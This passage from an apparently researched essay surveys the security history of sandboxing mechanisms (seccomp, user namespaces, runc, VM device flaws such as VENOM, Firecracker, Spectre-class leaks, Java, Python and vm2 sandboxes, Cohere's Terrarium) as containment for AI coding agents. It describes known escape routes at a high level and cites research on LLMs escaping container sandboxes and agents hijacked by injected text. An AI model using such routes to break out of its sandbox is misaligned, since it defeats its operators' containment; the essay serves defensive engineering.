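The flexible version also allows much weaker settings. Arcangeli's original permitted only a handful of system calls, while Docker's default filter permits most system calls. Two products advertised as using seccomp can therefore expose very different amounts of kernel code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for sandbox developers.

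The documentation's main warning to filter authors is not to mistake one system call for another, the kind of error Evans found in 2009. Kernel developers could fix that error once for everybody, but now each filter author has to avoid it separately. A newer option lets a filter pass a system call to a supervising program, which can read file names. This brings the race back, so the documentation tells authors to copy everything they intend to check, and only then decide.

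### User namespaces

At first, only a program with administrator privileges could create namespaces, the kernel feature behind both containers and bubblewrap. Ubuntu Wiki's *User Namespaces in Linux* describes the plan to let everyone create them safely. Inside a user namespace, an ordinary user can be root, but only over things the user already owns. The kernel keeps two user IDs for the same account, for example 0 (root) inside the namespace and 100,000 (an ordinary user) outside.

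Linux 3.8 completed the feature in February 2013 and opened it to ordinary users. A draft manual page from December 2012, *[PATCH 2/4] clone.2*, explains that it is generally safe to let this limited root use features reserved for root, because nobody inside the namespace can gain more privilege than the limited root has.

This was reasonable as an argument about permissions, but it assumed that the kernel code behind those permissions had no bugs. Some of that code, such as firewall configuration, had previously taken requests only from administrators. A bug there had mattered little because anyone who could reach it already controlled the machine, but now any program could reach it. Canonical's *Ubuntu 23.10 restricted unprivileged user namespaces* points out that even if user namespaces had no bugs themselves, they could still let an attacker exploit bugs in the code they expose.

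Sandbox makers wanted user namespaces so that they could avoid running a helper program as root. To restrict what a command can see, a sandbox has to create several other namespaces, which an ordinary user's program cannot do unaided. A root helper can create them, but a flaw in the helper can give an attacker control of the whole machine. With a user namespace, the sandbox can act as root just long enough to set up the other namespaces. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* (2015) describes user namespaces as the modern alternative to Chrome's root helper on Linux 3.8 and later.

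Bubblewrap needs user namespaces when Claude Code, Codex or Zed starts it without administrator rights. The developer's protection against the agent therefore relies on a feature that gives hostile programs more of the kernel to attack. How much more depends on whether the product's settings let a confined command create its own user namespaces.

Researchers started finding flaws within weeks of the release. On March 13, 2013, Sebastian Krahmer of the Linux company SUSE reported one that let an ordinary user become root. Cook (2013) forwarded the report to the Linux kernel mailing list and proposed blocking the combination of options that caused the flaw. Linux 3.8.3 fixed it, according to *CVE-2013-1858*. A week after Krahmer's report, the kernel developer Andy Lutomirski (2013), commenting on *Anatomy of a user namespaces vulnerability*, called the design "really neat" but saw "lots of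 room for bugs". Lutomirski already had at least two more flaws to publish once patches were ready.

The best figures on how useful user namespaces are to attackers come from Google. In 2020 it extended its reward programme to cover its cloud container service and the Linux kernel underneath. According to Google's *Learnings from kCTF VRP's 42 Linux* (2023), the top reward rose from $50,000 in 2021 to $91,000 in February 2022 and $133,000 that August. By June 2023 researchers had submitted 42 kernel exploits. Google found that 44% of the exploits it saw needed user namespaces, according to Canonical.

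Turning the feature off would not necessarily stop 44% of attacks. Researchers seeking the reward had good reason to take the easiest route, and some of them could probably have found another. Criminals may also choose different routes. Still, 44% is a large share for a feature that many programs never use.

Google's response focused on another part of the kernel, io_uring, a newer and faster way for programs to request input and output. Koczka (2023), in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring*, announced limits on it in Google's products. Google had also been trying out changes that make common kernel attacks harder.

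User namespaces also expose flaws in the kernel's networking code. Johansen (2023), in *Update unprivileged_userns_restriction*, cites a 2020 flaw in the handling of raw network packets and a 2022 flaw in the firewall code. In 2023 Kevin Rich found another flaw in the firewall code and submitted it to Google's programme. Ubuntu based that flaw's priority rating on the fact that an ordinary user could exploit it through user namespaces to gain higher privileges (*CVE-2023-3777*).

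Kernel developers fixed such flaws one at a time and left the feature available. Several Linux distributions added a switch that turns it off for ordinary users, but Ubuntu's developers point out that the switch applies to every program those users run and can break applications that need user namespaces. For version 23.10, released in October 2023, they introduced a restriction based on AppArmor, a Linux security system with separate rules for each program. The restriction lets them allow the feature for programs that need it and deny it to the rest.

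This is a sensible compromise, but it adds a new way to misconfigure the machine. Where the restriction is active, bubblewrap cannot build the agent's sandbox without a rule that permits it to create user namespaces. Instead of adding the rule, an impatient developer may lift the restriction for the whole machine, which makes the sandbox work but also gives every other program access to the extra kernel code again.

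### Docker and runc

Docker, released in 2013, addressed a packaging problem. A program that worked on a developer's laptop often failed on a server that had different libraries. Docker bundles the program with its libraries into an image, which runs the same way on both machines. Namespaces keep one program's files and libraries from interfering with another's, and for this purpose the isolation only has to prevent accidents.

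Companies then began to run containers from different customers on the same machine, which meant that any customer could try to attack the others. More recently, developers have begun to run AI agents in containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker isolation because it is fast and compatible. The paper cites surveys that list more than 200 weaknesses across the container stack, from the hardware up to the applications. Only some of these would let a container reach its host.

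Besides the kernel, researchers examined runc, the program that creates containers for Docker and many similar tools. In a standard installation, runc runs as root on the host while handling files and settings that may come from an attacker. A bug in runc can therefore let a container reach the host even when the kernel has no flaw. Serious bugs of this kind became public in 2019, 2024 and 2025.

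| Disclosed | Kind of flaw | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 11, 2019 | Runc did not protect its own program file on the host | A malicious container could gain root access to the host | Docker 18.09.2, the same day |
| January 31, 2024 | Runc left a reference to a host directory open | A crafted container could reach the host's files | runc 1.1.12, the same day |
| November 5, 2025 | Three flaws in runc's checks on files while it sets up a container | A malicious container could escape or crash the host | runc 1.2.8 and 1.3.3, the same day |

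Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski found the 2019 flaw. Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk found the 2024 flaw, which Rashidi cites as an example of what agent sandboxes inherit from the container software underneath them. Lei Wang and Li Fubang were among those who contributed to the 2025 findings.

All of these finders reported privately first, so a fix was available on the day the public learned of the flaw. Anybody who updated at once was exposed to a publicly known flaw for a few hours at most. We can't tell from the same-day fixes how long the flaws had existed, or how long the patch delay was, which is the time between a flaw becoming known and a given machine being fixed. A cloud provider can update all its servers centrally, but a developer's laptop stays vulnerable until its owner installs a new version of Docker.

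How often runc handles hostile files also depends on how the container is used. A web server's container may start once and run for weeks, but an agent's software may send each command separately into a running container, and with Docker that normally means calling runc every time.

In both 2019 and 2025, runc's maintainers pointed to user namespaces as a protection. User namespaces can make root inside the container an ordinary user outside it, so a container that reaches the host's files can do much less with them. On a server, an administrator can set this up for Docker and still forbid ordinary programs to create user namespaces. A laptop user who runs bubblewrap without administrator rights cannot combine user namespaces with that ban, because bubblewrap is one of the ordinary programs it would block.

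## How virtual machines and processors fared in the shared cloud

People who distrust containers often recommend virtual machines, but their use has also changed. They began as a way to share an expensive computer by giving each person or department what looked like its own machine. These users usually belonged to the same organisation, so the isolation mainly had to stop one user's mistakes from disturbing another. Unlike chroot's developers, the people who worked on virtual machines treated isolation as essential early on. Ormandy and Tinnes, in *Virtualisation security and the Intel privilege model*, trace the requirement to Popek and Goldberg in 1974. Ideally, the guests on one host behave like separate physical computers.

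Companies later used virtual machines to move the work of many servers onto one, and to test software. In both cases the guest normally ran the owner's programs. Two other uses brought in hostile guests. Security researchers ran malware in virtual machines so that they could watch it, then discard the machine and start again from a clean copy. Cloud companies rented virtual machines to strangers. In 2009 anyone with a valid account could rent a small one from Amazon for ten cents an hour (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, 2009).

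Garfinkel and Rosenblum also warned, in *When Virtual is Harder than Real*, that copying virtual machines so easily undermined security assumptions about how many machines a network has, where they are and when they receive updates. For example, a machine restored from an old copy lacks every security update installed since the copy was made. For the same reason, operators who give each agent a fresh environment have to keep the master copy up to date.

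### Hostile guests

In *On virtualisation* (2007), Tavis Ormandy, of Google's security team, examined whether an attacker confined to a guest could break out onto the host. He reports several ways to do it, most of them through flaws in simulated devices. An operating system is written to work with a disk controller, a network card and a graphics card, so software on the host imitates these devices and takes instructions from the guest. Nonsense instructions may freeze the screen on a real graphics card, but if a simulated card mishandles them, the attacker may gain control of a process on the host.

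One of the flaws was a missing check in code that moves blocks of the picture around the simulated screen. Normally only the guest's administrator can send commands directly to a device. But drivers often rely on the device to check commands, so in theory an ordinary program inside the guest could also trigger such a flaw. According to SC Media, a security news outlet, many of the flaws were in the simulated network and graphics cards of QEMU, an open-source program that imitates whole computers, and many also applied to other virtual machine products. Ormandy reported the flaws to the makers and supplied patches where possible.

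Finding mistakes like these takes little insight. *HYPER-CUBE* (2020), a paper on testing hypervisors, describes a tool called IOFUZZ that only writes random values to random ports, the addresses through which a guest controls some of its devices. In *Selective Dynamic Analysis of Virtualized Whole-System Guest Environments*, Henderson used a more refined kind of random testing on 18 of QEMU's simulated devices and found bugs in six. Over 80% of the crashes and hangs appeared within the first day.

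So people could search this code cheaply and continuously well before AI agents. But a crash alone doesn't show that an escape is possible, so a skilled person still had to work out whether an attacker could use it to take control. In Dinaburg's 2026 trial, an agent did much of that work too.

Ormandy called a virtual machine "just another layer of software between you and the attacker" and advised administrators to plan for its failure. They should switch off simulated devices they did not need, keep the software up to date, and run the virtual machine with as few privileges as possible, as they would a server exposed to the internet. Ormandy mentioned chroot as one way to limit the damage. A malware researcher commenting on the post objected that makers were not selling virtual machines as a cure for malware, since security research was just one more use for a tool that many administrators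 used to consolidate servers. That was probably true, but it meant researchers were relying on the isolation for a purpose that many buyers did not have in mind.

### An obsolete floppy drive

VENOM, a flaw made public on May 13, 2015, closely fitted Ormandy's description. SC Magazine's *‘VENOM’ vulnerability enables virtual machine escapes* credits Jason Geffner, of the security company CrowdStrike, with finding it in QEMU's simulated floppy disk controller. The flaw was a roughly ten-year-old buffer overflow, a mistake that lets data spill past the end of the memory set aside for it. Few people still used floppy disks by then, but many virtualization products contained the same code.

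An attacker with access to one virtual machine could potentially take over the host and read the data of other virtual machines on it. Rapid7's *How Poisonous is VENOM (CVE-2015-3456) to your Virtual Environments* (2015) warned that this applied to companies with their own QEMU or Xen systems and to customers of cloud providers that used them. (Xen is a hypervisor that borrows some of QEMU's device code.)

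Some operators had already limited the damage. Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015) explains that the usual tool for managing virtual machines on Ubuntu ran QEMU under a special user account with limited access to the host, and that an AppArmor profile restricted it further. An attacker who escaped the guest through the floppy controller flaw would land in another sandbox, built from ordinary Linux mechanisms. This left the flaw in place but made it much less serious.

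VENOM also weakens the argument that years of heavy use make a mechanism trustworthy. QEMU and Xen had many users, and researchers were studying them. Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee (2013) had analysed the code and published flaws of Xen and of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and had counted hostile guests among the attackers. But hardly anyone had a reason to exercise the floppy controller. Anthropic's engineers prefer standard components because these have survived many attacks. That argument is much weaker for a forgotten part of a product than for the parts attackers have actually tried.

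### Firecracker's smaller target

Despite flaws like these, most security engineers did not give up on virtual machines. In *Poacher Turned Gamekeeper*, Wojtczuk (2014) argued that people should keep using hypervisors to isolate malware because the alternative, a sandbox inside an operating system, was worse. Such a sandbox depends on the system's kernel, and the Windows kernel alone has a vast attack surface. But Wojtczuk added that designers of a hypervisor meant to hold malicious code have to minimise what it exposes.

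Amazon's Firecracker, released in November 2018, does this, although Amazon built it largely for speed. Amazon's Lambda service runs short pieces of customers' code on demand. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) says that Lambda first used traditional virtual machines for security. Customers then asked for faster scaling and shorter delays, which Amazon's engineers did not think those machines could provide. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* also says that existing virtualization was not designed for event-driven work that may be brief.

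*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a research conference paper, presented the design. Firecracker and KVM share the work of running a guest. KVM runs the guest on the real processor and intercepts any instruction that needs special privileges. It passes the request to Firecracker, an ordinary program on the host, which carries it out with normal system calls. *Firecracker* (2021), a summary of the paper, points out that this division keeps Firecracker very thin, since it has to provide only the basic features a minimal Linux guest needs. It can leave out the floppy drive and most of the other old hardware that QEMU imitates.

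The engineers built Firecracker from crosvm, a virtual machine program that Google wrote for its Chrome OS laptops. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, describes Firecracker as a minimal replacement for QEMU written in Rust. Rust is memory-safe, so its normal rules prevent most buffer overflows. This removes much of the risk of another VENOM, though a programmer can still write a check that permits the wrong thing. Firecracker also applies a seccomp filter to itself, which limits the system calls an attacker can make if a guest takes it over.

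Firecracker's threat model suits agents better than those of most older mechanisms. The slides for the paper *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* describe Firecracker as purpose-built for "secure, multi-tenant" services, in which customers who have no reason to trust each other share a server. Its designers therefore had to assume from the start that a guest might attack the host or another customer. An agent influenced by injected text is in much the same position as a hostile customer.

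However, Firecracker could leave out devices only because Lambda's customers did not need them. An agent that works on a graphical desktop would need some of them. A 2026 flaw in the Linux kernel beneath Firecracker also showed that a small virtual machine program does not make the code underneath it safe.

### Why processors kept results apart but not timing

Every mechanism described so far relies on the processor to keep programs out of each other's memory. The processor's specification defines what each instruction must do, including whether a program may read a given location in memory and what number it gets back. It generally does not define how long the instruction takes, so designers were free to make processors faster in any way that left the results unchanged.

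Main memory is slow, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. Programs on the same machine may share a cache. One program cannot read another's data there, but it can detect the slowdown when the other program's data displaces its own. Information that leaks through timing or some other side effect travels through a side channel.

Cryptographers had known about the general danger for years. *Timing Leaks Everything* (2018) traces this kind of attack to a 1996 paper in which Paul Kocher used timing to attack encryption software. Yet *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) reports that processors' isolation features still mostly do not address such leaks. These features enforce rules about what a program may access and leave the operating system to deal with side channels as researchers discover them.

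In the cloud, an attacker could now rent a virtual machine on the same physical computer as the victim's. Ristenpart and colleagues studied this on Amazon's service in 2008 and 2009. They assumed that Amazon and its hypervisor could be trusted and excluded flaws in the management software, so the attackers they considered were other paying customers. In one experiment, they rented 1,785 small virtual machines over 18 days and shared physical computers with 141 of 1,686 targets. When they used 20 virtual machines to try to share a computer with a particular target, they succeeded about 40% of the time, for a few dollars.

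Sharing a computer with another customer gave the researchers rather coarse information. They could tell how busy that neighbour was and estimate the traffic to its website. In a laboratory copy of the cloud, they could also measure the timing of keystrokes. They did not steal encryption keys, though they thought it possible in principle but harder because of the noise from other customers. Microsoft's *New Type of Cloud Computing Vulnerability?* (2009) reports Amazon's reply that the techniques would not work in practice.

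The researchers' preferred remedy was to let customers who were worried about neighbours pay for exclusive use of a physical machine, which required no change to the processor. They argued that, with good planning, the extra cost need not exceed that of one partly idle machine for each type of virtual machine a customer rented.

### Spectre and Meltdown

The leaks that became public in January 2018 were far more serious, because a program could use them to read the contents of memory. They came from speculative execution, another way to save time. When a processor's next step depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory, waiting may take several hundred clock cycles, so the processor guesses and carries on. If the guess is right, it has saved time, and if not, it discards the work and goes back.

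When a processor discards the results of a wrong guess, it does not undo every side effect. Data that it fetched during the discarded work may still be in the cache, where timing can reveal it. Under the right conditions, an attacker can use these traces to work out secrets that the specification does not allow the attacker to read. People had assumed that wrong guesses had no security consequences because the program never receives the discarded results, as Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Spectre Attacks*.

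Spectre and Meltdown exploit this in different ways. Meltdown lets a program read the kernel's memory and, through it, the memory of other programs. The discoverers' site, *Meltdown and Spectre*, credits three teams with discovering Meltdown independently and says nearly every Intel processor since 1995 was potentially vulnerable to it. Spectre makes a correctly written program leak its own secrets. Two people reported it independently, and Kocher and colleagues confirmed it on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based phone chips.

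The basic design had therefore been on the market for more than twenty years. It does little harm on a computer that runs only trusted software, because an attack program has to run there first. Browsers and clouds, however, run untrusted code. A browser runs code from almost every page its user visits, and Kocher and colleagues wrote a program in JavaScript, the usual language for such code, that read data from the browser process it was running in. Cloud companies sold strangers time on the same processors. A coding agent that installs packages and runs whatever they contain gives an attacker a similar opportunity.

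Meltdown also affected older isolation mechanisms differently. The discoverers' site lists two kinds of cloud provider as vulnerable. Some used Docker or similar containers, which all share the host's kernel. Others used Intel processors with an older technique for running guests under Xen and had not yet installed the patches. Even a perfectly configured container could not have stopped Meltdown, because the attack exposed the kernel's memory.

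Nobody knows whether criminals used either flaw at the time. The discoverers pointed out that an attack would leave no trace in ordinary log files. The lack of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

### Repairs and their price

Makers of operating systems could repair Meltdown in software. The Linux repair further separates a program's view of memory from the kernel's, and the processor has to switch between the two whenever the program makes a system call to request something from the kernel. Programs that make many system calls therefore slow down more than programs that spend most of their time calculating.

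Spectre was harder to fix. Software makers could block particular known attacks, but Kocher and colleagues expected a sound solution to need new processor designs and a clearer specification of what a processor may leak. Turning off speculation would remove the cause, but *Design high-confidence computers using trusted instructional set architecture and emulators* (2025) notes that this significantly reduces performance and that safer forms of speculation also reduce it somewhat.

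Makers have therefore added protections one at a time, some in the hardware and others in the operating system or hypervisor. Oleksenko and colleagues report that several of these protections were incomplete or did not work at all. Makers also left some leaks unfixed because the repair would be burdensome and the danger seemed small.

To look for leaks more systematically, these researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a tool that runs random programs across a boundary, such as the one between two virtual machines, and compares what leaks with a model of known leaks. In 88 machine-days of tests on six Intel and AMD processors, it raised only two false alarms and found four new leaks. One exposed one virtual machine's cached data to another, and a second exposed the kernel's recently stored values to ordinary programs. The researchers told the processor makers in June 2024 and published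 in July 2025, and AMD issued guidance on repairs.

In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed another leak, VMScape. Processor makers had tried to stop guests from influencing the host's guesses but had covered only the most obvious case, according to the abstract reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*. A malicious guest could still read memory from QEMU on the host, and SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that this could expose encryption keys. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* gives the speed as 32 bytes a second and lists AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake as vulnerable. An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, so even at this slow rate the attacker's main difficulty is finding it.

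The Linux developers' repair clears the processor's record of past guesses before control returns to QEMU. It typically reduces speed by about 1%, though Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* warns that the slowdown is greatest for work that switches often between the hypervisor and QEMU. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing protections on its processors can deal with the problem and that its engineers were helping Linux developers apply them. Each repair of this kind may reduce speed only slightly, but operators have to install it on top of all the earlier ones.

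In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT got past protections added by earlier Spectre repairs. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, describes the weakness as a brief gap between when the processor clears its state and when it uses it. AMD issued a repair, and Intel paid the researchers a bounty. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026) that AMD's warning covers its Zen 1 to Zen 4 designs. On a Zen 2 machine, an ordinary user's program found and read the file of scrambled Linux passwords in five out of ten attempts, after 18 minutes on average. The attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine, as an agent can.

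Newer processor families have the same problem. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany and KU Leuven in Belgium found all the main forms of Spectre on several commercial chips that use RISC-V, an open processor specification. They read kernel memory from one of the chips at 338 bytes a second. Linux has since accepted some patches, but RISC-V chips vary widely, and developers cannot simply copy the protections they wrote for Intel or Arm.

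In late September the research group VUSec announced Branch Target Reuse, an attack that works on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Kovacs (2026) reports in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that it targets compilers that translate code as a program runs. Browsers, language runtimes and the operating system's kernel contain such compilers. Fadilpašić (2026) treats the attack in *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns targeting JIT engines* as the latest use of the 2018 Spectre flaw.

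How much this matters for agents depends on who else uses the machine. On a laptop where the agent is already allowed to read nearly every file, it gains little from a slow leak from memory, although it could obtain a password that exists only there. On a server that runs agents for many customers, the same leak could expose one customer's keys to another without any program making a forbidden request. A microVM does little to prevent this if both customers' code runs on the same vulnerable processor.

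Engineers could strip down the virtual machine instead of abandoning it because almost nobody needed the parts they removed. Smaller virtual machines also started faster, so Amazon had a commercial reason to do much of what Ormandy had recommended for safety. Processor makers have the opposite incentive because speculation accounts for much of their chips' speed, and a cloud company cannot remove it from chips it has already bought. An operator who does not want to rely on the next repair can still use the remedy Ristenpart and colleagues proposed in 2009 and run each customer's agents on a separate physical machine.

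## What became of sandboxes inside Java, Python and JavaScript

Kernels, hypervisors and processors confine a program from outside, but some programmers have tried to do it from inside, with the programming language itself. Code in Java, Python or JavaScript needs a runtime, a program that runs the code, manages its memory and supplies standard functions. A language sandbox loads untrusted code into a runtime that is already running trusted code, and tries to keep the untrusted code away from files, the network and the trusted code's data.

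Suppose a company's website lets customers write scripts to format their invoices. In an operating-system sandbox, each script would run in its own process, and the kernel would block it from opening files it had no right to read. In a language sandbox, the script runs inside the website's process, so the kernel gives it the same permissions as the website. The sandbox therefore has to stop forbidden requests before they reach the kernel. A script that gets past the language's rules can do anything the website can do, such as read the customer database.

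Programmers accept this risk because a language sandbox is fast and convenient. The script starts without a new process and can use the website's data directly instead of receiving a copy. But the script may also be able to escape the sandbox through anything it shares with the website.

### Java applets and the Security Manager

Sun Microsystems introduced Java in 1995. Its best-known early use was the applet, a small program that a browser downloaded with a web page and ran on the visitor's computer. (Java's runtime is known as the Java virtual machine, but it is an ordinary process with no kernel of its own.)

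Sun's engineers knew that applets might be hostile. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from Java's developers, Java 1.0 already had a Security Manager, which let local code use files and the network but blocked applets from doing so. This was feasible because Java's standard library had only eight core packages, and their code could call the Security Manager before any risky operation.

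So Java's designers, unlike chroot's, had the right attacker in mind from the start, but researchers still found serious flaws almost immediately. In 1996 Drew Dean, Edward Felten and Dan Wallach of Princeton University published a study of Java and two browsers that ran applets, HotJava and Netscape. They blamed some flaws on programming mistakes, and others on the design of the language or on browser features that interacted in unplanned ways.

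Java then grew quickly. Version 1.1 added database connections and reflection, which lets a program inspect and sometimes alter other code while it runs. The developers no longer wanted to give all local code full access, so version 1.2 treated all code as untrusted by default and let users grant it particular permissions. The library eventually had dozens of permissions and hundreds of checks. OpenJDK admits that some permissions let code take a series of harmless steps that together did something requiring a much stronger permission. Kamp and Watson had worried about the same problem when they considered splitting up root's power for the FreeBSD jail.

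Criminals took full advantage. According to Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, Java was their number one means of attack in 2013 and 2014.

Holzinger, Triller and colleagues (2016), in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, tried to find out what had gone wrong. They collected 87 public exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The flaws with official identifiers dated from 2003 to 2013. After the researchers tested the exploits and merged duplicates, 61 remained. Of these, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three leaked information, and two only stopped something from working.

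More than half of the 61 exploits used parts of the library that untrusted code was not supposed to reach. Another common cause was the confused deputy, which is trusted code that an attacker gets to act on their behalf. Some of Java's library functions skipped a permission check if the code that called them directly was trusted, even if that code was acting for an applet. Attackers used confused deputies of this kind in 22 of the exploits. Only four exploits relied on library code that had explicitly raised its own privileges. Holzinger and colleagues suggest that programmers find it easier to control privileges they grant explicitly than privileges that code gets because of its location, but they call for more research on this.

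They also found that repairs often closed one hole without removing its cause, so attackers could replace the blocked step with a similar one. One exploit for a 2013 flaw in Java 7 still worked, with minor changes, on a later release of Java 8.

These figures reflect published exploits better than criminal attacks, which may have favoured other flaws. One security research company had supplied 52 of the original 87 exploits, and another 22 came from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security. Still, the 56 complete bypasses are hard to dismiss, because the sandbox's makers had designed it to contain hostile code and had been repairing it for years.

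Oracle, which had taken over Java from Sun, removed the browser plugin for applets from its version of Java in 2018. Java's developers then deprecated the Security Manager in 2021, telling users to stop relying on it because they planned to remove it. It had lost its main purpose when applets disappeared. Few developers used it on servers, because it slowed programs down and they had to work out every permission that a program and its libraries needed. Many simply granted all permissions. The Security Manager also could not address flaws like Spectre or 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. OpenJDK recommended isolating the whole runtime with containers and hypervisors instead.

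*JEP 486*, by Mullan and Buckley, proposed the next step, which was to change Java so that developers cannot turn on the Security Manager. The change took effect in Java 24, in March 2025. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* says a later version will remove the remaining programming interface.

One user, Lothar Kimmeringer, had used the Security Manager to control when an application could start other programs. Kimmeringer objected that an operating-system replacement would tie the application to one system, which Java had been chosen 20 years earlier to avoid. Bateman (2024), in *New candidate JEP*, replied that developers could add their own code to intercept calls that start other programs.

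### Python's restricted modes

Python's developers gave up on this kind of sandbox much earlier. Python once had two standard modules for running restricted code, rexec and Bastion. The developers disabled both in 2003 because of security holes they could not readily fix, and left them out of Python 3.

Other people kept trying to sandbox Python. In 2010 a developer known as Tav wrote a small sandbox and challenged Python's core developers to break it, which somebody quickly did. Victor Stinner thought the idea was still promising, added more protections and released the result as pysandbox that June. He hoped to make it part of Python once it was safe and stable.

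In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) explains why this never happened. A chat bot on a French Python channel ran people's code in pysandbox, and most of its users were trying to break out. Someone found the first flaw after three months, and a second came to light just after Stinner had fixed it. More followed seven months later. In 2013, contestants in a security challenge found two more in less than a day. Stinner fixed those too, but had by then concluded that the design itself was wrong.

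One of the last two flaws allowed a function unrelated to opening files to reveal their contents. Blocking the functions that open files was therefore not enough, because any other function in the runtime might give access indirectly. To trust pysandbox, a reviewer would have had to check the core of Python, where two directories alone contained more than 126,000 lines of C code. That is over twelve times the size of the seL4 kernel, which took experts years to verify.

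Stinner's other reason was that he considered pysandbox impractical for anything much harder than arithmetic. Each repair had blocked another ordinary feature, until a program in the sandbox could not delete an entry from a dictionary, one of Python's basic data structures.

Stinner advised people to put the whole Python process inside an external sandbox, and mentioned seccomp as one way to build it. The warning on pysandbox's page is "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!" Nick Coghlan, another core developer, agreed in *The pysandbox project is broken* (Coghlan, 2013). He pointed to Java's many flaws and trusted only operating-system mechanisms, and even those only slightly.

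The idea of a restricted mode for Python came back in 2016, when someone on the developers' mailing list invited others to break a new one. *Challenge* (D'Aprano, 2016) quotes Stinner's answer that even a sandbox that looks tiny exposes a huge amount of code. Python's text strings alone depend on about 20,000 lines of C.

### The withdrawal and return of vm2

Node.js, the usual runtime for JavaScript outside the browser, has a module named vm that runs code with its own set of global variables. The documentation says the module is not a security mechanism and warns against running untrusted code in it.

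Patrik Simek's vm2 is an attempt to build a sandbox on top of that module. Its intermediary objects inspect everything that passes between the confined code and the rest of the program. An old description of the project, preserved in Socket's *vm2*, lists as a feature that it "is immune to all known methods of attacks".

This may have been true when Simek wrote it, but new methods kept appearing. On April 10, 2023, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published an alert titled *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Library*. Two more followed within six weeks, *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* and *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Sandbox Library*. The three alerts covered four flaws, each with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Each flaw could let confined code run commands on the host, and Simek repaired all four.

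In July Simek gave up on vm2, blaming the growing complexity of Node and describing "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible". The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* said that two critical flaws would not be patched and that instructions for exploiting them would become public in September, which left anyone who still depended on vm2 less than two months to replace it.

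Simek resumed work on vm2 in late October 2025 without explaining why, according to heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*. Another critical escape became public in January 2026 and was fixed in version 3.10.2. In May, CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* (2026) reported thirteen more critical flaws and urged developers to install version 3.11.2. The threat-tracking service OffSeq (2026) records another from September, fixed in version 3.12.2. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists more than 40 security notices for 2026.

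Not all of these were full escapes. Some only let confined code crash the host or outlast its time limit, and many affected only programs whose owners had given the confined code access to particular Node modules. People were probably also searching harder for flaws than in 2023. But several of the notices concern earlier repairs that turned out to be incomplete, a problem Holzinger and colleagues had also found in Java. Three years after the first withdrawal, there is no sign that the flaws are running out, although on the repair view a sandbox that has had this much attention should be getting harder to break.

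vm2's maintainers now admit this themselves. Their current description of the project warns that "New bypasses will likely be discovered in the future" and that vm2 should not be anyone's only defence. They still consider it suitable for code from fairly trustworthy authors, such as the writers of approved plugins. For code from complete strangers they strongly recommend stronger isolation, and their suggestions include Docker, gVisor and Firecracker.

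Many programs still include vm2, which shows that a maintainer who withdraws a mechanism cannot make other people stop using it. Snyk, a security company, puts vm2's downloads at nearly 1.5 million a week, averaged over a year. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this is not a count of users, and we can't tell how many users run hostile code in it.

### The same design for AI-generated code

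Language models gave developers a new reason to want a quick, cheap sandbox. A model that answers questions about a spreadsheet may write a short Python program for each answer, and starting a container or virtual machine for each program is slow and expensive. The AI company Cohere released Terrarium for this purpose. SourcePulse's *cohere-terrarium* describes it as a sandbox for untrusted code from language models, for developers who build data agents.

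Terrarium runs Python inside a Node.js process using Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, which is a code format that browsers and other programs can run. A WebAssembly program normally has its own memory and can use only the functions that its host provides, so a mistake in Python's C code should affect only that memory. This design seems much safer than pysandbox, but Terrarium's developers also gave the Python code some JavaScript objects that belonged to the runtime outside WebAssembly.

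Those objects were the weak point. In April 2026, CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-5752, that let confined code escape into the Node.js process and run commands as root. OSV's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026) gives it a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Jeremy Brown found the flaw with the help of AI.

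Terrarium normally runs inside a container, so an attacker who gains root access there does not automatically control the host. The attacker could still read secrets stored in the container, reach databases and other services on its network, and perhaps escape the container. The harm would depend on the strength of the container, which is the older isolation mechanism, and on what the operator had made accessible from inside it.

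The CERT Coordination Center had notified Cohere of the flaw on February 19, about two months before publishing its notice. According to the notice as revised on April 24, version 1.0.1 fixes the flaw and is the final release. Cohere has archived the project, and users must either install that version or switch to another tool. The official record of the flaw, as reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026), lists 1.0.1 as affected, but it was last updated the day before CERT revised its notice.

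### Why withdrawal was possible

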